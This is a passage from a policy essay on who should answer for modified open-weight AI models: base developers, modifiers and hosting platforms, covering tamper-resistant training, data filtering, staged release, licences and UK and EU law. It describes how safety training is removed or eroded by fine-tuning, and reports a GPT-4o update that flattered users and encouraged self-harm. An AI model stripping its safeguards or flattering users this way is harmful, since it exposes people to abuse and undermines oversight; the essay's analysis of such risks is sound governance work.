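The outputs don't reliably identify the model either. An image file sometimes lists the model, software and adapters that produced it, but IWF notes that offenders can often remove this information completely. A developer can build a watermark into its image software, but a person who runs the model locally controls that software and may be able to turn the watermark off. Often, IWF's analysts can recognise an abuse image as artificial only because they know the child and know that the event never happened, which doesn't help them identify the model that made the image.

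Text is no easier to trace. Tests that can link a passage to a model may require a lot of text, and a phishing email has only a few sentences. Malware may also combine code from several models with code the attacker wrote or copied.

Investigators who find a modified model on a suspect's computer still have to show that the suspect used it for the crime. They also have to show that it made a difference, since a search engine or a closed model might have worked just as well.

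These difficulties probably make misuse of closed models look more common relative to misuse of modified models than it is, because providers of closed models can observe and report misuse. The lack of confirmed attacks with modified models is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. But it would be a mistake to assume that many attacks are going undetected. OALABS identified the models in its case from the hacker's own files, and someone's use of an uncensored model could be discovered the same way.

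## Should the developer of the base model answer for later modifications?

An investigator may never find out who removed a model's safeguards, but will usually know who trained the original. Meta, Alibaba and Z.AI have offices, staff and money, while a modifier may be a pseudonymous account that has published a single file. The base developer also decides whether to release the weights, and every later modification depends on that decision.

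### Why the base developer is the obvious choice

Developers who release weights today can foresee that other people will remove the safeguards. Hugging Face already has thousands of uncensored models. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, as Axios reported.

Precautions also have to come before release, when only the developer can take them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because users download their own copies, more than three million times a month.

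Developers cannot foresee every change to their models. Further training of the model behind GLM-5.2 more than tripled the number of ExploitGym hacking tasks it could solve, and tests of GLM-5.2 alone would have given little warning of that. But developers can predict that people will remove a model's refusals. A law could hold them responsible only for predictable changes, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required reasonable care over derivatives.

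### Regulating upstream

Williams and colleagues compare three ways governments could address the risks of modification: regulate modifiers, require base developers to reduce the risks of later modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing law on damages. They expect the second, which they call regulating upstream, to be necessary wherever governments regulate base developers at all. Otherwise a developer could meet its legal duties with safeguards that a modifier then removes.

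The approach also has practical advantages. It leaves thousands of small modifiers outside the rules. Several base developers say they already do some of the work, such as checking whether further training would make a model more dangerous, so a legal duty would partly extend existing practice to their competitors.

The main duty Williams and colleagues suggest is for a base developer to identify which modifications are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, then add safeguards where feasible and appropriate. They also list more specific duties. The last column of the table covers whether a developer could still carry out each one for a model that anyone can download.

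| Duty | Example from Williams and colleagues | With openly released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Look for modifications that would increase the risk | Possible before release |
| Safety margins | Take stricter precautions if the developer will allow certain modifications | Possible before release |
| Information | Tell modifiers about the model's capabilities and limits | Possible |
| Licence terms | Forbid fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards | Easy to write, hard to enforce |
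| Vetting | Refuse access to people who have broken the rules before | Only while the developer controls every copy |
| Monitoring | Watch for training on chemical or biological weapons data and cut off access | Not possible |
| Limits on modification | Prevent fine-tuning above 10% of the original compute | Not possible |

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. Even for closed models, the 10% limit would not stop anyone from removing refusals.

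They add that a regulator with power only over base developers could not act against a modifier when the developer's precautions failed, and that a company might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. For open-weight models, then, regulating upstream mainly means regulating what the developer does before release.

### Testing the model as an attacker would leave it

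In an ordinary safety test, the tester sends harmful requests to the model and records the answers. Tse and colleagues explain that this gives only a lower bound on how dangerous the model could become. To get closer to the upper bound, testers have to modify the model and then measure what it can do.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of this kind in 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They adapted gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse and compared the results with those of other open and closed models. They did this to estimate the marginal risk of a release, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. OpenAI then released the weights.

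This kind of testing addresses much of the objection about foresight, because the developer only has to estimate how much a capable attacker could get out of the weights, without predicting who will modify the model or why. One thorough test can also inform decisions about thousands of derivatives, and the base developer is much better placed to run it than a hobbyist who has spent a few dollars on fine-tuning.

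Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Tests run with the safeguards in place are therefore most misleading for the largest models. The researchers recommend giving outside auditors full access to the weights and repeating the affected tests whenever the developer makes a material change to the training, the tools or the form of release.

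Comparing each new open model with existing ones can still make every release look acceptable if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, though together they may add a great deal of risk. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A developer that hopes to release a model also benefits from finding that its rivals' models are nearly as dangerous, which is a good reason to have someone else check the comparison.

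### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing refusals is easy because the harmful knowledge is still in the model's weights. If the developer instead filters documents about dangerous viruses out of the training data before pretraining, the model learns much less about them. A modifier then has to find the missing material, prepare it for training and teach it to the model, which takes more expertise than removing refusals.

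Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences. They cite three studies from 2025, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models given protections after training. Filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* also took little computing, less than 1% as much as training the model, but it removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report this drawback, although several of them worked on *Deep Ignorance* and have an interest in its success.

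Wallace and colleagues, however, found data filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The details of the method seem to matter, but Casper and colleagues say results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. A regulator who asked only whether a developer had filtered its data would therefore learn little about how well the model was protected.

Filtering training data seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues find that it gives less durable protection against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. It has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. Even a model trained on well-filtered data can use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

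Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. A company that sells a coding assistant can hardly remove code from its training data. GLM-5.3's hacking ability also improved during post-training, after any filtering of the pretraining data would have happened.

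Filtering is weaker still against deepfakes, the best-documented harm, because people who make deepfake adapters supply their own pictures of the person they want to depict. The developer of an image model can remove sexual material and pictures of abused children from the training data, which Casper and colleagues describe as a widely recognised safety measure, but cannot remove pictures that someone else adds later. A legal duty to filter would therefore make most sense for chemical and biological weapons, and would do less to protect the women and children whose likenesses people already misuse.

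### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering comes too late for a model that has already been trained. In tamper-resistant training, the developer instead tries to build safeguards into the finished model that would cost nearly as much to remove as training it again. Researchers proposed several such methods in 2023 and 2024, including one in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024).

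Later research cast doubt on this early promise. Four months after that paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues warned in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the usual tests could make such defences look stronger than they were. Tse and colleagues describe a similar problem with "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Some methods only hid the knowledge, and researchers recovered it by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls tamper resistance promising but hard to achieve robustly.

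Developers have been slow to adopt tamper-resistant safeguards. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute examined open-weight releases from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, and found no such safeguards in any of them.

Developers therefore could not comply with a law that required tamper-proof models, because nobody can make them. A regulator could instead ask developers to measure how hard their safeguards are to remove and to use better methods as they appear. But stronger safeguards only delay the first uncensored copy unless they deter even the most determined modifier.

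Researchers are also trying to put dangerous abilities in separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release. According to Tse and colleagues, this has so far worked only at small scale.

### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer that cannot make a model tamper-resistant can still delay its release. After announcing GLM-5.3, Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It published them on August 28, 2026. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, because it later wrote its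 risk framework with Z.AI.

The delay gave defenders some time. Axios reported that Z.AI invited maintainers of open-source software to have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. In principle, they could fix some of those flaws before attackers had the weights.

But two weeks is much shorter than the head start of several months that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for security teams with the best closed models. After the evaluation, GLM-5.3 was still as easy to modify as any other open model. Z.AI had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out.

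The licence does little to fill the gap. According to a Chinese news report on the release of *GLM-5.3*, the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement covers a few very large cloud companies, but not a modifier who publishes an uncensored copy for free.

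Staged release would be more useful if the developer were willing to stop at one of the stages. Tse and colleagues point out that giving access only to vetted researchers or approved users keeps many of the benefits of openness. The developer can then look at the evidence before deciding whether to widen access. A delay with a fixed end date mainly gives others time to prepare for a release the developer has already decided on.

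### What developers have to do now

The EU places the clearest duties on base developers. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation requirements, but providers of models with systemic risk must still meet the Act's heavier duties. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets out how they can do so. According to Tse and colleagues, it covers evaluation, testing against attacks, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

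Some of these duties suit closed models better than open-weight ones. A developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Securing the weights against theft matters only until release, after which anyone can download them. Evaluation is the most useful of the four duties for open-weight models, provided the developer also tests what the model could do without its safeguards.

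Tse and colleagues go further in their November 2026 framework, which sorts models into three zones by risk. A developer may release a model freely only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and its likely derivatives, including uncensored ones. A model in the middle zone should have a restricted or staged release, with both the developer and hosting platforms taking precautions. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release.

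The rule for the lowest-risk zone makes the base developer responsible for considering uncensored derivatives in advance. But in discussing governance, Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible if someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after release. They say that developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders each need internal controls, because the original developer's controls don't come with the weights.

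That position is defensible, because a developer can assess a model carefully and still release one that someone later misuses. It also benefits Z.AI, which helped write the framework and would be among the first companies to face claims if base developers had to answer for derivatives. Under the framework, each developer decides which zone its own model belongs in. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits most strongly for open models that are more capable than the best closed ones, which few open models would be. Independent checks would be more valuable for less capable models that are already dangerous but that the developer still wants to release.

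### Would strict duties end open release?

A developer that must pay for whatever others do with its weights may keep them private. That would reduce misuse, but it would also reduce research and competition. Williams and colleagues likewise worry that developers under pressure from regulators would forbid useful modifications as well as harmful ones.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examine how a related kind of rule would affect the decision to release. In their model, a regulator sets a minimum degree of openness, θ, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and a developer whose AI model is less open than this pays a penalty, p. The developer and a company that wants to fine-tune the AI model agree how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make it, and the other company decides how much to improve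 it.

The developer meets the openness requirement if the penalty for staying closed is at least as large as the net cost of opening the model. Qiu and colleagues calculate the break-even penalty as:

p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also equals the revenue it earns. When the developer opens the model, it gives up some of its share of that revenue, δ, and pays for documentation and release, a cost that rises with α₀. In return, it gains reputation, ε, and saves on hosting, c.

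Suppose that α₀ is 1, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01, as in one of their examples. Suppose also that the two companies split the revenue equally and that fine-tuning adds little, so α₁ is about 1 as well. To make the developer open the model halfway, the penalty has to reach 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) = 0.67, or about two-thirds of the model's revenue. If the model performed five times as well, the penalty would have to be five times as large.

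This penalty falls on developers that are too closed, and a rule about harmful derivatives would instead fall on those that release their weights, but the same formula gives a rough idea of that rule's effect. A developer would subtract what it expected to pay for harm by derivatives from the penalty it avoided by opening the model. With a penalty of 0.8, the developer in the example would open the model only if it expected to pay less than 0.13. A government that rewarded openness with legal exemptions, as the EU does, could cancel the reward by making developers liable for derivatives.

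Qiu and colleagues leave safety risks out of their analysis and generally treat greater openness and performance as good, so their analysis cannot show whether fewer open releases would be a loss. That depends on which models developers kept private. If the expected cost reflected the likely harm, the developer of a small translation model would have little reason to fear releasing it, while the developer of a model that could write working exploits would have good reason to delay release. Unlimited responsibility for every derivative would be much harder to defend, because even the translation model's developer could not rule out a ruinous claim.

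A duty to take specified precautions before release would be easier to plan for. The developer would know the cost in advance and could show that it had complied. The main danger is that the precautions become a formality, particularly while nobody can say how well a filter or a tamper-resistant safeguard has to work.

### When the base developer is abroad

Modifiers often start from Chinese models, and American regulators would have great difficulty enforcing any of these duties against their developers. If the United States imposed strict duties only on its own developers, modifiers could use Chinese models instead.

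In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees consider such derivatives far harder to trace than the Huawei telecommunications equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

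The report's evidence from companies is useful here, although the report is mainly about dependence on China and the chairs want to promote American alternatives. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

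An American regulator therefore has no sale or contract to control. Z.AI published GLM-5.3 worldwide even though it was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. The usual financial incentives may also be weaker. The House committees describe Chinese developers that sustain heavy losses with help from state funds, and a government that wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Such a developer might keep releasing weights despite a penalty that would stop a private company.

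The EU has somewhat more leverage, because the AI Act also applies to foreign providers that place models on its market, and the Commission can fine them. Fines are a weaker threat to a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money outside Europe than to a company with European customers or assets.

China could impose its own duties. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought China might soon change its approach. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions might reduce the supply of new weights but would not affect weights people have already downloaded.

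Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions were breached within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used that model as released, a rule about later modifications would not have applied. Either way, holding the developer responsible would have required South Korea to pursue a company in China as well as the attacker.

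The House chairs' proposals would instead apply mainly to American users. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of their 12 recommendations, including an AI bill of materials, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. American law can easily be enforced against a company such as Airbnb, which both customises a model and runs it in the United States. But a ban on using the models in federal contract work would not affect an anonymous modifier who doesn't want such work.

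## Should the person who modifies the model answer for it?

A base developer can foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, but the modifier is the one who does it. The modifier also knows which training examples they used and what the new model is for. Dolphin's makers, for instance, hold users responsible for whatever the Venice model produces, but they knew they were building a model that would rarely refuse.

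Williams and colleagues suggest that harm may be easier to foresee for someone who adapts a model to a particular field. A company that fine-tunes a model for clinics has good reason to think about medical errors that the base developer never considered. A regulator with authority over modifiers could also act against a dangerous derivative without going through a base developer in another country.

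### Which modifiers to regulate

Williams and colleagues call this option "regulate downstream". They write that duties should ideally apply only to modifiers whose changes create an unacceptable risk, and only if the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. A regulator can't measure these conditions directly, so it needs a trigger that tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to evade, and doesn't cover too many people. The table lists some triggers they consider, and its last column applies each one to someone who spends a few dollars removing a model's refusals.

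| Trigger | Main weakness | Covers cheap removal of refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| The modifier's revenue or staff | Poor guide to risk | No |
| Cost or computing used for the change | Misses cheap changes, and modifiers can stop just below the line | No |
| Training on chemical, biological or nuclear data | Hard to separate from ordinary science | Rarely |
| Improvement in capability | Requires tests after the change | No, because abilities barely change |
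| Change to safety features | Ignores the size of the change and may be too strict | Yes |

Their own proposal covers only people who modify base models that are already regulated. It applies to modifiers who intentionally or knowingly make significant changes to the safeguards, or who have another reason to believe that their modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the base developer, a large gain in a dangerous skill, or heavy use of computing. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the computing threshold very high at first, for example at 10% of the threshold for regulating base models. They would allow an exemption if the base developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

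This proposal would catch deliberate changes that the EU's one-third rule misses, while sparing most businesses. The exemption could also apply to many makers of small uncensored models, as long as somebody had tested the base model.

A covered modifier would have to register with the authorities, stating which model they changed, how, and what they intend to do with it. They would also have to show either that the change doesn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that they have dealt with the risk by adding safeguards or restricting where the model runs. Someone who publishes an uncensored version of a highly capable model could hardly show either, because the model is meant to lack safeguards and anyone can run a downloaded copy anywhere. The proposal would therefore, in practice, ban the publication of such models.

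Williams and colleagues also list lighter duties a regulator could choose from, including testing the modified model, updating the base developer's documentation and reporting safety incidents to the base developer. Incident reports make sense for a company like Venice, which runs its model as a service. They make less sense for a modifier who only publishes a file, because that person learns little about what people do with it.

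They don't recommend imposing any of this yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and duties on base developers, and regulate modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm. In 2025, they found verifiable cases of harm "surprisingly scarce". For image models, the IWF's discovery of 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum is much stronger evidence than they had, but the evidence for text models is still thin. By their standard, the case for direct duties is therefore better for image adapters than for uncensored chatbots.

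### Altered drugs and modified aircraft

Other industries already have rules for people who change someone else's product. A company that makes a generic drug has to show that the drug matches the original, for example in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can make minor changes to an approved drug after notifying the regulator, but needs approval in advance for major ones.

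Aviation has similar rules. A company that designs new wingtips to reduce an airliner's fuel use needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. If a modification is extensive enough, the regulator may treat the result as a new aircraft.

Williams and colleagues conclude that modifiers could be required to show that a changed model meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, with little or no oversight of minor changes. The comparison with generic drugs suits compressed copies particularly well, because a redistributor offers the copy as equivalent to the original. Kadadekar's tests show that it sometimes isn't equivalent.

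But the comparisons depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. Regulators approve the original drug or aircraft before anyone sells it, so they have a standard to judge changes against. Few base models have gone through anything comparable. A company that modifies aircraft is also identifiable, sells a costly product, and can afford certification. Someone who fine-tunes a model for $8 can't pay for months of testing and has no factory to inspect.

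A food industry rule might be easier to apply to modified models. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product and whom they supplied it to. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers could keep a record of the original model and their changes, which would cost almost nothing. The record would help investigators when an uploader has not named the base model.

### Safeguards lost by accident

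A rule that covers only deliberate changes would miss people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues reported this problem in the same 2023 paper in which they cheaply weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data could damage the safety training of both open models and models that customers modify through a paid service.

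Later experiments showed the same effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers trained adapters for two chat models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both models became substantially less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound. After harmless fine-tuning, these models could still recognise a harmful request but were less likely to refuse it.

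Those researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested other people's published derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 15 public benchmarks to measure compliance with harmful requests, help with hacking, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. Three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote.

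The eight models in the Llama group complied with harmful requests 4.9 percentage points more often, on average, than Meta's official chat version. One of the eight is Meta's base model from before instruction training, not a fine-tune of the chat version. Without it, the average increase is 3.1 points. The four Qwen derivatives showed no loss of safety on average, but refused harmless requests 20.1 points more often. Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is systematic but "not a uniform safety collapse".

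Individual models varied widely around these averages. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for programming, complied with harmful requests 13.5 points more often than the original. Another Qwen derivative, adapted to operate other software, complied 18.5 points less often but refused far more harmless requests. In the Llama group, a coding model lost slightly more safety than a model whose maker had tried to remove its refusals. The modifier's intention and the description on the model's page are therefore poor guides to how the model behaves.

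The sample is too small and unusual to show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such damage. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Their results still show that accidental damage is common enough for a careful modifier to check for it.

### What a modifier can be expected to know

A modifier often can't find out how the base developer trained the model to refuse requests or which weaknesses the developer found. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that plan to build the model into their own systems. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this duty generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk.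 A modifier who starts from an exempt model therefore has no right to this information under the Act. Even with a systemic-risk model, someone who publishes a derivative without building a system around it may not be entitled to it.

In July 2026 the EU strengthened a separate right to information, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a company that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one can ask the original provider for documentation, details of known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this by specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

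A modifier can compare how the original and modified models answer, using only a standard set of harmful and harmless requests. The modifier doesn't have to know why the answers changed, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to explain a base model that its developer has kept largely secret.

Requiring this comparison would also fix a weakness in the proposal from Williams and colleagues. Its triggers depend on what the modifier did knowingly or had reason to believe, so a modifier who avoids testing can truthfully say they noticed nothing. If every commercial modifier had to run a basic test, they would no longer benefit from not knowing. Redistributors could run the same test on compressed copies.

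Modifiers can repair some accidental damage to safeguards with little computation. Han and Takahashi made a small add-on from each original chat model that a modifier can load with any derivative of that model, without further training. Preparing it for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single GPU. On the Llama derivatives, it cut compliance with harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the average loss in safety. On the Qwen derivatives, it reduced general ability and increased needless refusals more than it did on the Llama derivatives. Anyone with the files can leave the add-on out, so it helps only with modifiers who want the safeguards back.

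### Why licences bind so few modifiers

Base developers can already set conditions for modifiers through a licence. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found that 85% stated a licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4%.

Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues left it out of their count. Including it would nearly double the share of models with a policy. Qwen is one of the most popular starting points for uncensored models. Someone who removes the refusals from an Apache-licensed Qwen model probably doesn't breach the licence.

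An acceptable use policy is hard to enforce even when a modifier knows about it. Its restrictions generally bind only people who have agreed to them in some form, whereas a permissive licence grants rights to everyone without requiring agreement. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. If the developer also releases the model under Apache 2.0, that licence's broad rights conflict with the policy's restrictions and may override them.

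A deeper problem is that open-source licences are copyright licences, and copyright may not cover model weights. Copyright normally requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues doubt that weights meet this requirement, though no court has settled the question. If weights aren't protected, a modifier may not need the developer's permission to copy or change them, and the developer would have to rely on a contract that the modifier may never have accepted.

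Enforcing the base model's licence also depends on the developer wanting to do so, and suing a hobbyist would cost far more than it could recover. A woman depicted by a deepfake adapter generally can't enforce the licence herself because she isn't a party to it.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would record the models and machine-written data that shaped a model, where its safety training came from, and how it behaved in realistic tests of misuse. They also propose a licence based on Apache 2.0 but written for AI. It would refer to models and outputs instead of source code, state whether people may train other models on the outputs, and include the acceptable use policy as part of the licence.

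The safety card would give honest modifiers much of the information that the AI Act doesn't entitle them to. The survey suggests the card would have to be compulsory, or at least a condition of hosting, because more popular models don't have better documentation. The licence would remove the conflict between permission and policy. Chae and colleagues would have people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, to make them more likely to read the terms. That would work for the first download, but someone who gets a repackaged copy from another account might never see the terms.

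### Models built to abuse

Criminal law can apply to people who never accepted a licence. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, creates an offence aimed at models built to produce child sexual abuse images. Making such images with AI was already illegal in the UK, but according to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), the fine-tuned models were not. The factsheet describes a web page with links to models that generated images of 128 named victims.

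Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating these images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition of a thing includes programs, electronic information and services, so it easily covers an adapter. Prosecutors don't have to trace a particular image to the model, which avoids one of the main difficulties in proving harm.

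The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. The government says it won't criminalise AI developers, only people who optimise models for abuse. Someone who had a model has a defence if they didn't know, or have cause to suspect, what it was, and ministers can authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. The offence did not take effect at Royal Assent. In late August the official text of the section that creates it, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still labelled "prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force.

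The EU bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

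The regulation bars a company from putting a system on the market if the system is intended to produce such material. It also bars a system with an innocent purpose if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, the user can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by describing its product as a photo editor.

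It is unclear how the ban applies to the tens of thousands of adapters that depict real people. Most have no openly sexual purpose, but a user can combine one with a model that produces nude images. Whether the base developer is also responsible could depend on whether loading an adapter counts as a significant technical modification. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model generally becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as an interface. A lone adapter file may therefore fall outside the EU ban, although the regulation's preamble mentions open-source releases. The British definition avoids this problem. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. The guidelines could settle some of these questions.

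### Would a purpose test work for text models?

A purpose test works well for child abuse imagery because the output is illegal almost regardless of who asks for it. The training material is also often strong evidence of the modifier's purpose, since nobody trains a model on pictures of abused children for an innocent commercial reason.

The same uncensored text model can help a novelist write a violent scene, a security team test its own network, and a criminal write malware. Its maker can truthfully say that they intended only to stop needless refusals. A prosecutor would have a better case against someone who trained a model on fraud scripts and advertised it to fraudsters, or who built an imitation of WormGPT. A test based on the maker's purpose could therefore cover some of the openly malicious applications on GitHub, but few of the general uncensored models they are built on.

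Lawmakers could instead borrow the EU's second test and ask whether a harmful result is foreseeable and whether the model has reasonable safeguards. An uncensored model would nearly always fail this test. But the law would first have to list the outputs that no model should give to the public, and few kinds of text would qualify. Detailed help with making a chemical weapon might. An explanation of how a software flaw works probably would not, because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

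A third possibility is to treat removing safeguards as the forbidden purpose, but only for base models that tests have shown to be dangerous without them. This resembles Williams and colleagues' proposal, with a ban instead of registration. It would not apply to the novelist's small model but could cover an uncensored GLM-5.3. Safety researchers also remove safeguards to measure the worst a model can do, so they would need an exemption like the British one for testing.

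### Finding the modifiers

Regulators can enforce these rules only against people they can identify, and the makers of uncensored models are numerous and often pseudonymous. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers may ignore rules that they can't afford to follow or don't expect anyone to enforce. If they do, a register would list law-abiding companies and omit the people the regulator most wants to find.

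Holding modifiers responsible is harder across borders. The British offence extends to UK nationals and companies that act abroad, but a foreign modifier working overseas would usually be out of reach. The EU would have similar difficulty with a foreign hobbyist.

Direct duties are most practical for companies that sell a modified model or use one in their business, because they can pay for a basic test of whether it refuses harmful requests. These companies' models also matter out of proportion to their number, since one popular service can bring a modified model to thousands of people who would never download it. For anonymous modifiers, narrow criminal offences are more promising than registration or paperwork, because police can obtain account records and pursue the few most serious offenders.

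Even a successful prosecution comes after the modified model is published, when other accounts may already have copied it. The threat of prosecution could still reduce the supply of new uncensored models if it deterred the few most prolific modifiers.

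## Should the platforms that host modified models answer for them?

A host can delete a modified model even when nobody can identify the person who modified it or reach them abroad. Hosts are also few and easy to find. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over three million models. Most of the deepfake adapters that Hawkins and colleagues counted were on a single site, Civitai. A regulator would deal with a handful of companies instead of thousands of accounts, and a company can take a file down within hours, while a prosecution may take years.

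But hosts didn't make the models, and they can't easily tell what a model does, because its weights are a long list of numbers that a moderator can't check by looking, as they could a video. Models are also hard to classify because they are partly content and partly tools. An adapter trained on one woman's photographs holds her likeness much as a picture does, so a host can judge it by whom it depicts. A chatbot modified not to refuse requests has many lawful uses, and a host would have to judge it by what users might ask.

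### What a host controls

Removal is only one of a host's options.

| Control | What the host can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Upload rules | Require a named base model, or consent from the person depicted | Uploaders can lie |
| Search and ranking | Leave a model out of search results and recommendations | A direct link still works |
| Labels | Warn people about a model's content or missing safeguards | A warning may attract the wrong users |
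| Access gates | Ask for an account, proof of age or agreement to terms | Copies elsewhere have no gate |
| Running the model | Block requests, check outputs or switch an application off | Covers only models on the host's own computers |
| Removal | Delete a file or close an account | People keep the copies they have downloaded |

Hosts already inspect uploads for some dangers. The page *Hugging Face*, from Australia's online safety regulator eSafety, describes the host's partnership with Protect AI, a company that scans models for malicious code. The scans protect the person who downloads a model, but not anyone that person might use it to harm.

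A host has the most control when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face offers about 1.5 million Spaces, which are small applications that people use in a web browser. Every request to a Space passes through Hugging Face's service, so the company could in principle screen requests as the provider of a closed model does.

### A policy that depends on purpose

Hugging Face's rules, as archived at ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". They also forbid attempts to generate malicious code. According to the site's copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the company can remove content and suspend accounts. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute settlement body.

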